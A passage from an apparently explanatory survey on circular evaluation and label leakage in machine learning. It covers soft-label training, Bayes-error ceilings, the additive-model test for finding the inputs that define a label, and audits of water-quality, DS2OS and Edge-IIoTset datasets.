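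*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 annotators had decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Singh and colleagues used the same pairs, along with ambiguous photographs and texts rated for politeness. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) adds a test on emotions in text, where an example can have several labels.

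| Source | Task | Hard score, trained on hard → soft | Distance from soft target, trained on hard → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giordano and colleagues | Emotion in speech | 0.731 → 0.736 | 1.223 → 0.510 |
| Naryzhnyi and colleagues | Script types (pages) | 0.541 → 0.509–0.522 | 0.290 → 0.251–0.256 |
| Kohli | Sentence pairs | 0.769 → 0.778 | 0.226 → 0.136 |
| Singh and colleagues | Sentence pairs | 0.518 → 0.553 | 0.367 → 0.319 |
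| Singh and colleagues | Photographs | 0.785 → 0.781 | 0.596 → 0.406 |
| Singh and colleagues | Politeness | 0.520 → 0.520 | 0.430 → 0.361 |
| *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* | Emotions in text | 0.616 → 0.607 | 0.681 → 0.548 |

The hard score is accuracy except in the two rows on emotions. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence except for the scripts, which use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant, and emotions in text, which use a cross-entropy loss. Distances are therefore comparable only within a row. In Singh and colleagues' results, the divergence fell by 32% on the photographs, 13% on the sentence pairs and 16% on the politeness ratings. The average is about 20%, not the 32% they report.

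Training on soft targets barely changes the hard score in most rows, but it always brings the probabilities closer to the votes. In speech, the hard score changes by half a point, while the Brier score falls from 0.236 to 0.162. A researcher who looked only at hard scores would conclude that the choice of training labels doesn't matter.

On the most ambiguous examples, soft training may lower the hard score. On the 97 pages where the expert did not clearly favour any script type, accuracy was 44% after hard training and 24% to 28% after soft training, although the soft-trained models were much closer to the expert's scores. These pages come from only 16 manuscripts, so the loss could be due to chance. Giordano and colleagues also found some loss on tied recordings, while the divergence fell from 2.121 to 0.671. Part of the advantage of hard training on ties could be circular, because the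 software always breaks a tie in favour of the first emotion in its list, and a classifier trained on the results can learn this pattern.

The comparison on distances has its own weakness. It favours soft training, which works by reducing the divergence from the training targets or a very similar measure. Naryzhnyi and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison "is not neutral". They still think the result means something, partly because label smoothing brought the predictions no closer to the expert's scores than hard training did (0.300, against 0.290). Label smoothing moves a little of a hard label's probability equally to all the other classes, which makes a model less confident without giving it any new information.

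Kohli deals with the problem more thoroughly, with three safeguards against circular scoring. The training and test sentences never overlap. The main result uses two measures that none of the models trained on, the Brier score and the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement. In a further run, the models trained on the votes of 80 annotators and were tested against the votes of the other 20. When all 100 annotators supplied both the training and test targets, the correlation was 0.643 for soft training and 0.487 for hard training. With the held-out annotators it was 0.577 and 0.425, so the advantage of soft training stayed almost the same. Label smoothing did no better than hard training in either case.

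The held-out annotators serve the same purpose as the nine fresh trials. Scoring against their labels shows that the model's good score isn't just due to chance in particular votes. But they came from the same pool as the other annotators and read the same sentences, so the test can't reveal a misreading that the whole pool shares. Such a misreading is a problem if the test is meant to measure what logically follows from what, though not if it is meant to measure how such people read sentences.

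Kohli also found that the number of annotators needed depends on the measure. Three annotators per sentence pair achieved 81% of the improvement in the divergence but only 51% of the improvement in the correlation, which took about 20 annotators to reach 89%. The divergence depends mostly on the probability of the most popular answer, which a few votes estimate well, while the amount of disagreement also depends on the rare answers.

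### A ceiling on accuracy

Soft targets can also be used to estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any model could reach. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) does this by averaging min(c, 1 − c) over the examples, where c is the soft target for class 1. The calculation requires neither a model nor the inputs, so a hospital could do it with doctors' stated confidence alone, without releasing any patient data.

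If four examples have soft targets of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.6, the smaller probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.4. They average 18.75%, so an accuracy above 81.25% is suspect. Four examples are far too few, since the estimate could be off by 34 points at 95% confidence. With 10,000 examples, the margin is 0.7 points.

In this example, always answering "class 1" reaches the ceiling, because every target is above one half. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) therefore extends the method to measures that weight both classes equally. For the same four targets, the lowest possible average of the two classes' error rates is 31.5%, while always answering "class 1" gives 50%. *Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification* extends the estimate to more than two classes.

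The ceiling holds only if the test labels behave like random draws from the soft targets. If 60% of annotators say "poor" about a certain kind of room, a model can always predict the majority's answer, but it can't always predict the answer of an annotator picked at random. A similar mismatch explains why the CIFAR-10 model beat its estimated Bayes error. Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the model had in effect seen the test set, but its error was also below the estimate on newly collected photographs. When they replaced each official test label with a random draw from people's labels for the same photograph, the error rose to the estimate or slightly above it.

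Errors in the soft targets can move the ceiling either way. Using the share of a few votes as c makes the ceiling too high. Suppose c is really 0.6, so the best prediction is wrong 40% of the time. Three voters will be unanimous 28% of the time, which gives an estimated error rate of zero, and will otherwise split two to one, which gives an estimate of one third. The average estimate is therefore 24%. Ishida and colleagues can remove this bias if the truly more likely class is known for each example, by averaging the share of votes for the other class instead of taking the smaller of two noisy shares.

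Usually nobody knows this, but Ushio and colleagues showed in 2025 that the bias is often small anyway. It shrinks quickly as the number of votes grows, except for examples where c is close to one half. For CIFAR-10, with about 50 votes per image, the earlier upper bound on the bias was 55.7 percentage points, and theirs is less than 0.3.

Soft targets that are too cautious make the ceiling too low, as happened when people had to judge shrunken photographs. Ushio and colleagues correct for this with isotonic calibration, which needs one hard label per example. They sort the examples by soft target, then replace the targets with the non-decreasing sequence closest to the hard labels in squared error. Suppose five examples have soft targets of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and hard labels of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The new sequence is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the estimated Bayes error falls from 38%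 to 20%. With enough examples, the method estimates the Bayes error correctly as long as the original soft targets were in the right order.

Soft targets that are calibrated in the ordinary sense can still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. Suppose two perfectly distinguishable classes each contain half the examples. A soft target of 0.5 for every example is perfectly calibrated, because half of the examples are in class 1, but it gives an estimated Bayes error of 50% when the true one is zero.

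These corrections all concern how well the soft targets describe the label. For circular evaluation, it matters more which label they describe, and in the warehouse this changes the ceiling a great deal. All four rows below are for a model whose only input is the number of successful starts.

| What the soft target describes | Estimated Bayes error | Ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector's label from the same nine trials | 0% | 100% |
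| Whether p exceeds one half | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| The label from nine fresh trials | 17.2% | 82.8% |
| Whether the machine starts tomorrow | 27.3% | 72.7% |

A model can score 100% on a label defined by a rule over its inputs, so a perfect score is not suspicious if the soft targets describe that label. The check works only if the soft targets describe the construct the label is meant to measure. For example, no model could judge p correctly more than 87.7% of the time from nine trials, so an analyst who knew this limit would realise that a score of 100% must be measuring something else.

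Ishida and colleagues used reviewers' scores to estimate the Bayes error for decisions on papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and got between 6.8% and 9.6% depending on the year. Because the hard labels were the conference's own decisions, the estimate measures how predictable those decisions are from the scores, not how often they are right. It would be low even if the conference consistently followed reviewers who were wrong. Predictability and correctness are easy to confuse. Ushio and colleagues, who repeated the estimate with more years, describe such a figure as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one.

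Researchers sometimes treat the rate at which experts agree with each other as an informal ceiling on a model's accuracy, and this can fail for a similar reason. Specialists who classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity as normal or abnormal typically agree 82% to 88% of the time. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports that this limit doesn't apply to one widely used dataset, because a single team labelled it and a model can learn to copy that team's judgement. So a score above the experts' agreement rate doesn't show that the model recognises abnormal recordings better than they do.

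Isotonic calibration can hide the fact that a model's score exceeds the ceiling. Suppose an analyst corrects the soft targets (k + 1)/11, which give a ceiling of 72.7%, using the inspector's labels because no other hard labels are available. The inspector labels machines 0 if they have four or fewer starts and 1 if they have more. Isotonic calibration fits the closest non-decreasing sequence to these labels, and since they already never decrease as starts increase, it returns the labels themselves. The estimated Bayes error then drops to zero, and the model's score of 100% no longer exceeds the ceiling.

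## A statistical test that recovers the labelling rule

Comparing a score with its ceiling requires soft targets that describe the construct, which few datasets have. In 2021 Hagmann and Riezler proposed a test that needs only the inputs and the labels. It looks for the smallest set of inputs that reproduces the labels, and in good cases it also finds the rule's cut-offs. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler then tried it on more complicated medical definitions in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023).

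### One curve per input

The test uses generalized additive models, which come from biostatistics. A model of this kind gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

g(expected label) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

Here x₁ to x_p are the inputs, c is a constant, and f₁ to f_p are the curves, which the fitting program estimates from the data. Hagmann and Riezler use splines, which are curves made of smooth pieces joined at points called knots, so each curve can take almost any shape. The link function g adapts the sum to the type of label. The sum is usually the prediction itself when the label is a numerical score, and the log-odds of one class when the label has two classes. The log-odds is the logarithm of the class's probability divided by one minus that probability.

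An additive model of the log-odds of "poor" can express the office software's rule. In one such model, carbon dioxide contributes 0 up to 1,000 parts per million and 20 above that, dust contributes 0 up to 35 micrograms and 20 above that, temperature and humidity always contribute 0, and the constant is −10. A room within both limits then has log-odds of −10, which puts the probability of "poor" below 0.01%. If either reading is over its limit, the log-odds are at least 10 and the probability is above 99.99%. Plots of the four curves show two steps at the software's cut-offs and two flat lines. A neural network could learn the same rule, but the rule would be harder to read from its weights.

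The measure of fit is D². For numerical labels it is

D² = 1 − Σ(y − μ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the label, μ is the model's prediction and ȳ is the average label. A model that does no better than predicting the average for every row has a D² of 0%, and a model that reproduces every label has a D² of 100%. For other types of label, the formula compares log-likelihoods instead of squared errors.

### The two steps

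1. Fit a separate additive model to every subset of the candidate inputs, and keep the one with the highest D², which must be close to 100%. If several tie, keep the simplest. Hagmann and colleagues measure complexity in effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of parameters with a discount for smoothing.
2. Add the remaining inputs and look at their curves. If these are all flat at zero, the inputs from step one are defining features. Hagmann and Riezler call this flattening "nullification".

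The office table has four inputs and therefore 15 non-empty subsets. Four of them contain both carbon dioxide and dust, and all four fit perfectly. Step one selects the pair on its own because it is the simplest.

Step two is needed because a column can predict the label without being part of the rule. Stuffy rooms tend to be warm, so temperature would help to predict "poor" in a table without the carbon dioxide column. Once the model includes carbon dioxide and dust, temperature has no error left to reduce, and any bend in its curve would make the fit worse.

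Hagmann and Riezler derive nullification from the consistency of maximum likelihood estimates. As the data grows, the estimated model converges on the one that generated the labels, as long as that model is among the candidates. If the rule ignores temperature, the true curve for temperature is zero everywhere, so the estimated curve approaches zero too.

The argument holds only if a sum of curves can express the rule and no other such sum can. The second condition fails if the table records carbon dioxide twice, in parts per million and as a percentage. The model could then put half of the step on each column, and neither curve would have to be flat.

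The 2021 paper is an excerpt from an early version of a chapter in a textbook by the same two researchers. In a review of the book, also titled *Validity, Reliability, and Significance*, Futrell (2023) describes nullification as happening "in the limit of large data". With a finite table, the analyst has to decide when a curve counts as flat and how close to 100% the fit must be, because the test's definition gives no number for either. Hagmann and Riezler judge the curves from plots and report that the flat ones still look like zero lines when enlarged.

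### Patents

The patent experiment has a precedent in CLEF-IP 2010, a patent search competition where one team extracted applicants' citations from the query documents and added them to its search results. Other researchers later questioned whether the evaluation was valid, because examiners' citations helped define relevance and often overlap with applicants' citations.

Hagmann and Riezler's data pair Japanese patent applications with English patents. The three relations that make a patent relevant have different scores here: 3 for belonging to the same patent family, 2 for a citation by an examiner and 1 for a citation by the inventor. All other pairs score 0. The five inputs are an indicator for each relation and two measures of textual similarity. One measure compares the words in the two documents, giving more weight to rare words, and the other comes from a neural network.

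All four subsets that contain the three indicators have a D² of 100%. The indicators alone make the simplest model, with a complexity of 5, compared with 6.33 for the next simplest. Without the indicators, the two similarity measures reach a D² of 62% and both have clear curves, but their curves are flat in the model with all five inputs.

For the neural network, Hagmann and Riezler reduced the labels to relevant or not relevant. They trained it on 1,500 queries and tested it on 500 others. With all three indicators, its F1 score was 100%. When they set the indicators to zero in the test data, without retraining the network, its score fell to 0%. The test data still included the similarity measures, and the network trained on those alone, as reported earlier, scored 75.9%. Training with the indicators had left the network worse at using the text than one trained without them.

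### Intensive care

According to Heidelberg University's *Validity, Reliability, and Significance* web page, the 620 intensive-care patients were the adults who spent a complete stay in a 25-bed surgical unit in Mannheim between June 2016 and July 2017. Their organ-failure scores follow the SOFA (sequential organ failure assessment) system, which rates each of six organ systems from 0 to 4.

The liver score goes up by one point each time bilirubin passes 1.2, 1.9, 5.9 or 11.9 milligrams per decilitre. Hagmann and colleagues ran the test on bilirubin and four other blood measurements that correlate with the score. The other four alone gave a D² of 26%. Adding bilirubin raised it to 100% and flattened the other four curves. The bilirubin curve rose in steps at the thresholds in the official definition, so a researcher who had never seen that definition could have copied it from the plot.

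They also trained a neural network on 43 measurements, a slightly different set-up from the 2021 one that scored 98.1%. The results resemble those for patents, except in the last row:

| | Patents (F1) | Liver score (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features in training and test | 100% | 97% |
| No defining features in training or test | 75.9% | 76% |
| Defining features in training, set to zero in the test | 0% | 76.3% |

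An accuracy of 76% is no better than answering 0 for every patient, because about 76.3% of the test labels are 0. The network in the last row nearly did this, answering 0 in 99.7% of cases. The patent network failed in much the same way, but F1 is zero when a network finds nothing relevant, whereas accuracy can be high when a network always gives the most common answer. If Hagmann and colleagues had averaged the accuracy over the five possible liver scores, always answering 0 would have scored 20%.

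The 76% in the middle row doesn't prove that the network learned nothing without bilirubin. The network was no more accurate than the constant answer, but the other blood measurements clearly contain some information about the liver score, since four of them reach a D² of 26%. They may show that one patient is more likely than another to have a raised score, which wouldn't improve accuracy if 0 were still the best single guess for both.

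Setting an input to zero also replaces it with another value rather than removing it. Because Hagmann and colleagues had rescaled the measurements so that zero is the average, the network received an average bilirubin level for every patient. In the patent data, zero means "no citation". Both networks may have applied their rules correctly to false inputs. This ablation shows what a network relies on and imitates a common way of handling missing data. Staniek, Fracarolli and colleagues (2024) fill gaps with the average when forecasting clinical measurements in *Early Prediction of Causes (not Effects) in Healthcare*, though they also give the model a marker for each filled-in value.

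Hagmann and colleagues also ran the test on the kidney score, which has separate results for creatinine and urine output, and on the Sepsis-3 label. Their version of the label is positive if a patient has a suspected infection and a total SOFA score of at least 2 within 24 hours.

| Label | Inputs that the test selected | D² without them | D² with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent relevance | Inventor, examiner and family indicators | 62% | 100% |
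| Liver score | Bilirubin | 26% | 100% |
| Kidney score | Creatinine and urine output | 25% | 95% |
| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection | 6% | 98% |

For the first three labels, the test selected exactly the inputs that define them. For Sepsis-3, it missed the SOFA score, which is half of the definition.

### Auditing a model from its predictions

An auditor can also use this test on a trained model whose training data and parameters are secret. The auditor runs the model on a set of test inputs, puts its predictions in the label column, and fits additive models to the resulting table. Machine learning researchers call this distillation, and they call the original model the teacher and the simpler one the student. A hospital could use it to find out whether a product it is considering buying does more than apply a published formula.

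In the patent experiment, a student with the citation indicators reproduced the teacher's predictions with a D² of 100%, and its curves for textual similarity were flat. A student with only the similarity measures reached 69%. To check whether the procedure would find circularity in every network, Hagmann and Riezler trained a second teacher without the indicators and gave its student all five inputs. This time the similarity measures had strong curves.

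The audit also distinguishes degrees of circularity. When the teacher had only the inventors' citations (the network with an F1 of 83%), the student's curves still showed a strong contribution from both similarity measures. When the teacher had the examiners' citations as well, one curve went flat and the other showed a weaker contribution.

For the liver network, bilirubin alone reproduced the predictions with a D² of 99%, and its curve again had steps close to the official thresholds. As a control, Hagmann and colleagues also fitted a student to a network trained without bilirubin. Adding bilirubin to the student raised its D² from 34% to 39% and hardly changed the other curves.

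The steps are better evidence of the labelling rule than the 99%. Bilirubin might also dominate the predictions of a network trained on doctors' verdicts, because doctors look at bilirubin when they judge a liver. But those verdicts would be unlikely to change abruptly at 1.2, 1.9, 5.9 and 11.9 unless the doctors were using the same table.

Some of the audit figures are less stable. Without bilirubin, the student's D² for the liver network was 70% in the 2021 paper and 40% in the 2023 one, although both students had the same four remaining inputs. The networks were trained separately for the two papers, which may explain the difference. In the kidney audit, the 2021 paper lists urine output and bilirubin as the best pair, with a D² of 93%, but the kidney score doesn't use bilirubin. This is probably a mistake for creatinine, since the same passage later describes bilirubin's curve as flat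 once creatinine and urine output are in the model. If it isn't a mistake, the audit picked a wrong input.

In the second edition of their textbook *Validity, Reliability, and Significance*, Riezler and Hagmann (2024) write that the test applies "in principle" to any black-box model, including large language models that users can reach only through a company's servers. In practice, the additive model needs a table of measurable inputs. Clinical measurements already come in this form, but for free text the auditor has to decide which properties to measure, and the audit can only find a rule that uses those properties.

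### Too many subsets

The number of subsets doubles with each added input. Five candidates give 31 models, which a computer can fit quickly, but the 43 clinical measurements would give about 8.8 trillion. At one model per second, the search would take nearly 280,000 years.

Hagmann and colleagues therefore shortlist the inputs that correlate most strongly with the label. This works for bilirubin, where a higher level always means a higher score. It can fail when a rule gives low and high values the same label. Suppose the office software also wrote "poor" for rooms below 18 or above 26 degrees, and temperatures were spread evenly around 22. The cold and hot rooms would cancel out, so the correlation between temperature and the label would be about zero, and temperature would not make the shortlist even though it is a defining feature.

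A better shortlist would rank each input by the D² of its own curve, since a curve can fall and then rise again. This requires only 43 models, one per input. In theory, a single model with all 43 inputs would be enough, because nullification should flatten the curve of every input that isn't part of the rule. With real data, closely related inputs make the separate curves hard to estimate, so searching small subsets is a useful safeguard.

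### Rules that are not sums

The kidney result stops at 95% because the kidney score is the higher of two scores, one for creatinine and one for urine output, and a sum of curves cannot reproduce that rule exactly. When both scores are 3, the kidney score is 3. A model that adds 3 for each predicts 6, while a model that adds 1.5 for each predicts only 1.5 for patients who have just one of the two problems and whose kidney score is also 3.

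The approximation might well fit worse at a hospital where more patients have high creatinine but normal urine output. Most of the Mannheim patients with critically high creatinine also produced very little urine, so the model could get most scores right from urine output. Its curve for urine follows the official steps closely. Its curve for creatinine is rougher, because only patients with high creatinine and normal urine output show the effect of creatinine by itself, and there were few of them.

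How well a model fits the office rule depends on the link function. As before, let carbon dioxide be over its limit in 30% of rows and dust in 10%, independently. If the label is 1 for "poor" and 0 for "good", the best plain sum predicts 0.03 for rooms within both limits, 0.93 when only carbon dioxide is over, 0.73 when only dust is over, and 1.63 when both are. Its D² is 91.9%. With log-odds, the same inputs fit perfectly, because a sum far above zero still gives a probability close to 1. An analyst who tried only plain sums might conclude that the label depended on something besides the two readings.

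Another option is to add a surface for each pair of inputs, which can represent any rule that depends on two of them. The general formula in the 2021 paper allows such surfaces. But 43 inputs form 903 pairs, and a rule with three interacting inputs would still not fit.

More flexible models don't share this limitation. Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on worked examples of three medical definitions, including SOFA and Sepsis-3. On new patients, it applied the rules almost perfectly. For SAPS-II, a score of illness severity with more than a dozen components, it always derived the total correctly from the components. A model with 70 billion parameters that had only the definition and one example in its prompt derived the total correctly in 32% of cases. Every model performed worse when it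 had to forecast the next day's measurements before applying the rules. A network can therefore learn a rule that the additive model can only approximate, and in that case a low D² would not show that the network's evaluation is free of circularity.

### The missing organ-failure score

Hagmann and colleagues attribute the incomplete Sepsis-3 result to the data. Of 28,122 records with a suspected infection, only 522 had a SOFA score below 2. The other 98.14% were labelled positive, so the SOFA criterion rarely affected the label.

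This explanation accounts for the fit almost exactly. If a share q of all records have a suspected infection and a share p of those have a positive label, a model that uses only suspected infection has a D² of 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − qp). The dataset has about 404,000 measurement points, so q is about 7%, and the formula gives a D² of 98.0%.

The additive form probably also contributed. Sepsis-3 requires both conditions, and a plain sum can't represent that requirement because whatever it adds for a high SOFA score, it also adds for uninfected patients with the same score, whose label is always negative. When the model had both infection and SOFA, its D² was 98%. A model with log-odds could have come close to 100%, which suggests Hagmann and colleagues used plain sums.

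A more varied set of patients would not have solved this. Suppose half the patients had an infection and half had a SOFA score of at least 2, independently of each other. The best plain sum of the two conditions would predict −0.25 for patients with neither, 0.25 for patients with one and 0.75 for patients with both. Each prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 1/16. The variance of the label is 3/16, which makes D² 67%. No subset would come close to 100% in step one, so the test would identify no defining features, even though the label would be an exact function of two inputs.

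Cleaning the data by removing only the input that the test selected would leave the SOFA score in the table. Keeping the score would do little harm in Mannheim, but at a hospital where many infected patients have low scores, it would reveal much of the label. Hagmann and colleagues derived suspected infection from the first dose of antibiotics and the first blood culture, so the result also implies that a positive label in the Mannheim data means little more than that doctors had ordered both.

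### Reading a fit below 100%

A high D² doesn't guarantee that the test has found the whole rule. The kidney model reached 95% with every defining feature, but one patent model also reached 95% without the inventors' citations. The Sepsis-3 model reached 98% with only one of the two conditions, so no threshold for "close to 100%" would separate the complete feature sets from the incomplete ones.

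Labels can be partly circular even when D² is lower. In the office table without the dust column, a model could match 93% of the labels by learning the carbon dioxide limit, but carbon dioxide alone has a D² of 73% by the squared-error formula. That is not far above the 62% that the similarity measures reached in the patent data, where they were not part of the definition. The test detects labels that the inputs determine completely, but it cannot distinguish an input that is part of the labelling rule from one that is only a good predictor. It also cannot flag the inspector who dislikes warm rooms, because no formula produced his verdicts.

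Even a fit of 100% does not show where the relation came from. Hagmann and colleagues argue that nullification separates defining features from merely powerful ones, which holds as long as the powerful ones make some mistakes. A copy of the label accidentally left among the inputs would fit perfectly and flatten every other curve, just as bilirubin did. So would a measurement that identified a disease without error, in a study where an independent laboratory had supplied the labels. To tell these cases apart, the analyst has to find out how the labels were made.

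## Dataset audits that remove or isolate suspect columns

People who built a dataset can usually find out how its labels were produced, which outsiders often can't. In *AquaSense-ICS*, Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026) did this for their own water-quality data after models scored almost perfectly on the first release. They mainly used ablation, which means removing a suspect column or step and measuring how much the score changes.

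### A label that only its own definition could predict

A small computer beside a container of water stored 23,688 readings over about 25 hours, with long gaps. A probe in the water measured dissolved solids, and a sensor above it measured the temperature, humidity and gas content of the air. Neji and colleagues added four artificial signals for chlorine and cloudiness in a pipe network, then used a generative model to double the number of rows.

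The old label sorted each row into "Very Good", "Good" or "Poor" by comparing eight columns with thresholds. All eight were also inputs to the models, and the other 20 inputs were altered copies of four of them, for instance with a little noise added. The scores are macro-F1, which is the F1 score of each class averaged over the classes. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reached 0.996. Logistic regression, a linear model, reached only 0.80, as one would expect when the label is a set of thresholds. A single tree that received just the eight defining columns matched the label 99.47% of the time. (One passage of the paper counts nine inputs to the rule. A ninth input that the models never received might account for some of the tree's errors.)

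The ablation used the random forest:

| Rows and inputs | Split | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First release, all 28 columns | Random | 0.996 |
| The same without duplicate rows (there were none) | Random | 0.996 |
| The same without the 20 copies | Random | 0.987 |
| The same without the eight defining columns | – | No inputs left |
| Current release, measured rows, eight defining columns | Random | 0.976 |
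| The same rows and columns | Chronological | 0.341 |

Removing the copied columns hardly matters, because the original columns are still there. Removing the originals as well leaves no measurements to test a model on, because the only other numbers in the table were an identifier for simulated attacks and a model's confidence score. Hagmann and Riezler, by contrast, could still test their patent network on textual similarity after removing the citations.

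The abstract gives the forest's score as 0.9998, which isn't in either results table because it comes from a side experiment on the measured rows alone, with all 28 columns. The scores in the tables include the generated rows and are 0.994 for a single run and 0.996 for the average of five. The difference is small, but anyone comparing the abstract's 0.9998 with the 0.341 is comparing different inputs as well as different splits.

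Neji and colleagues also estimated how much each input contributed to the forest's predictions. The forest predicted the "water quality" label mostly from the air in the room. The three air measurements and their copies accounted for about 67% of the total contribution, and the chlorine and cloudiness columns for 0.3%.

### Why the score fell on later readings

Under the chronological split, the forest trained on earlier readings and predicted the labels of later ones. Neji and colleagues take the score's fall to 0.341 as a sign that most of the apparent performance was an artefact. But the fall is odd for a rule-based label, because the rule doesn't change over time and a model that had recovered it would keep applying it correctly.

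One possible reason is that the forest could predict the labels without the rule. The computer took a reading every second or two, so under a random split almost every test row has a nearly identical row in the training set. A nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the labels of the five most similar training rows, scored 0.983 on the first release.

The training period may also have lacked readings close to the thresholds. Suppose the office sensors recorded carbon dioxide levels below 800 and above 1,600 during the training weeks, but nothing in between. A tree would put its cut-off at 1,200, get every training row right, and then mislabel every later low-dust reading between 1,000 and 1,200. The earlier estimate that 1,000 examples locate a cut-off to within 0.05% depends on training and test rows coming from the same distribution.

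Macro-F1 may exaggerate the fall. Suppose all the later rows are "Poor", and the forest gets 98% of them right and splits the other 2% between the two remaining classes. Its F1 is 0.99 for "Poor" and zero for the other two, so its macro-F1 is 0.33. Neji and colleagues did this run only once. They give no accuracy or class counts for it, so we can't tell how many rows the forest got wrong.

A chronological split can therefore expose a model that looked up neighbouring rows, but not one that has learned the whole rule.

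### The replacement tasks

Neji and colleagues first tried a new quality label that compares six properties of water with published limits, using the probe's readings for dissolved solids and simulated values for the other five. All 20,795 rows with the necessary data were labeled "Very Good", whereas 72% of the same rows had been "Poor" under the old label. The new label isn't reliable either, because the probe was never calibrated and its readings are so low that they always get the top score. In any case, a classifier can't learn anything from a label with only one value, so the researchers dropped water quality as a target.

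The new prediction target is cyberattacks. A program altered some of the readings, for example by replaying old ones or adding a slow drift, and recorded what it did. The label comes from that record, so nobody has to calculate it from the readings.

On the chronological test, no model did better than labeling every window "normal". The test set has 819 normal windows of 30 readings each and 123 with a replay attack. Labeling them all normal gives an F1 of 0.93 on the normal class and zero on the attack class, for an average of 0.465. The random forest scored 0.465 because it did label every window normal. Logistic regression scored 0.417 and raised false alarms on 19.3% of normal windows.

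In another test, the researchers left one type of attack out of the training data and checked whether a model still ranked it as more suspicious than normal readings. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal window. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The forest averaged 0.64 over five attack types, ranging from 0.36 for replay to 0.88 for false data injection.

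These scores are more credible than 0.996, but they are weak evidence about the models. The training set for the first test contained only 18 windows with a replay attack, and the 0.88 comes from a single attack. Neji and colleagues see substantial room for improvement, but some of the attacks keep every reading within its normal range, and nobody has estimated how well an ideal detector could do.

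### Scoring one column at a time

An auditor who doesn't know the rule used to compute the labels can start by measuring how well each column alone predicts them. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (Chakravorty and Elsayed, 2026) uses a lookup score for this. There is no public dataset of cryptojacking (the use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency) from cloud services, so the paper uses DS2OS, which holds 357,952 records of traffic between networked devices, 97.2% of them normal.

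For each value v of a column, the lookup predicts whichever label is most common among the rows with that value. Its score is

L = Σ (n_v / N) · max_c p(c | v)

where n_v is the number of rows with value v, N is the number of all rows, and p(c | v) is the share of label c among the rows with value v. Every column in DS2OS scores at least 0.972, because always guessing "normal" already does. Chakravorty and Elsayed therefore rescale the score, using the share of the most common label, p_maj:

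L* = (L − p_maj) / (1 − p_maj)

L* is 0 for a column that doesn't improve on the constant guess and 1 for a column that predicts every label.

*Provenance, Not Behaviour* (Galal, 2026) uses three other measures to audit Edge-IIoTset, a popular dataset of attacks on industrial devices. The separation rate is the share of rows whose value in a column occurs under only one label. Normalised mutual information measures how much the column reduces uncertainty about the label. The third measure is how accurately a decision tree given only that column classifies held-out rows.

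Take 100 network connections, 80 normal and 20 attacks, and a column with three values:

| Value | Normal | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

1. The lookup gets 50 + 30 + 10 = 90 rows right, so L is 0.90. The constant guess gets 80, so L* is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5.
2. A and C each occur under one label only. They cover 60 rows, and the separation rate is 0.6.
3. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, −Σ p·log₂ p. It is 0.722 bits for the label. Once the value is known, only the 40 rows with B are uncertain, with 0.811 bits each, which averages 0.325 over all rows. The mutual information is the difference, 0.397 bits. Dividing it by the average of the label's entropy and the column's own entropy (1.361 bits) gives 0.38.

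If we add a serial number that is different for every row, the lookup has one row per value and gets them all right, so L* and the separation rate are both 1. Yet the serial number may be useless for predicting the next connection's label. Normalised mutual information is less misleading here, because the column's own entropy is large enough to bring it down to 0.20. Testing a tree on held-out rows would reveal the problem directly.

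In DS2OS, the timestamp column has the highest L*, at 0.998, but a column with so many distinct values would score highly whatever it contained. The ablation provides better evidence. A boosted decision tree model had an F1 of 0.999 on attacks with all 12 columns, and 0.90 with only the timestamp removed. Attacks in the dataset occur in consecutive blocks of time, so a model can usually use the timestamp to identify which block a record belongs to.

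After Chakravorty and Elsayed removed the other identifiers and addresses too, F1 fell to just over 0.8. Their final set of five columns gives an F1 of 0.59 and an accuracy of about 96%, slightly below the 97.2% from always answering "normal". Removing leakage explains only part of this loss. They also dropped two columns with an L* below 0.03 because of what the columns represent, and another that holds the content of each message, which a real detector might reasonably use.

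### Columns that show where a row came from

Four columns of Edge-IIoTset have a separation rate of exactly 1, on all 157,800 rows of the smaller version and all 2,219,201 rows of the larger one. These columns describe message fields that are often absent. The dataset's makers processed normal and attack traffic separately, and an absent field became "0" in the normal files and "0.0" in the attack files. The dataset's instructions tell users to treat these columns as categories, which makes "0" and "0.0" different values. Most people would never notice the difference, because the usual software for loading such tables reads both as the number zero.

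Galal followed the instructions and trained six kinds of model, each on 15 different splits. Five classified every test row correctly on every split, including naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the inputs as independent within each class. After Galal corrected the data, the best model had a macro-F1 of 0.950 and naive Bayes had 0.700. The correction also removed duplicates and replaced some text with summary features, and Galal didn't test each change separately. But duplicates made up only 0.52% of the rows, so most of the drop probably comes from the two spellings.

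A perfect score from such a weak model is a useful warning sign, but circular labels don't always produce one. Logistic regression scored only 0.80 on the old water label, even though a rule computed that label from the model's inputs.

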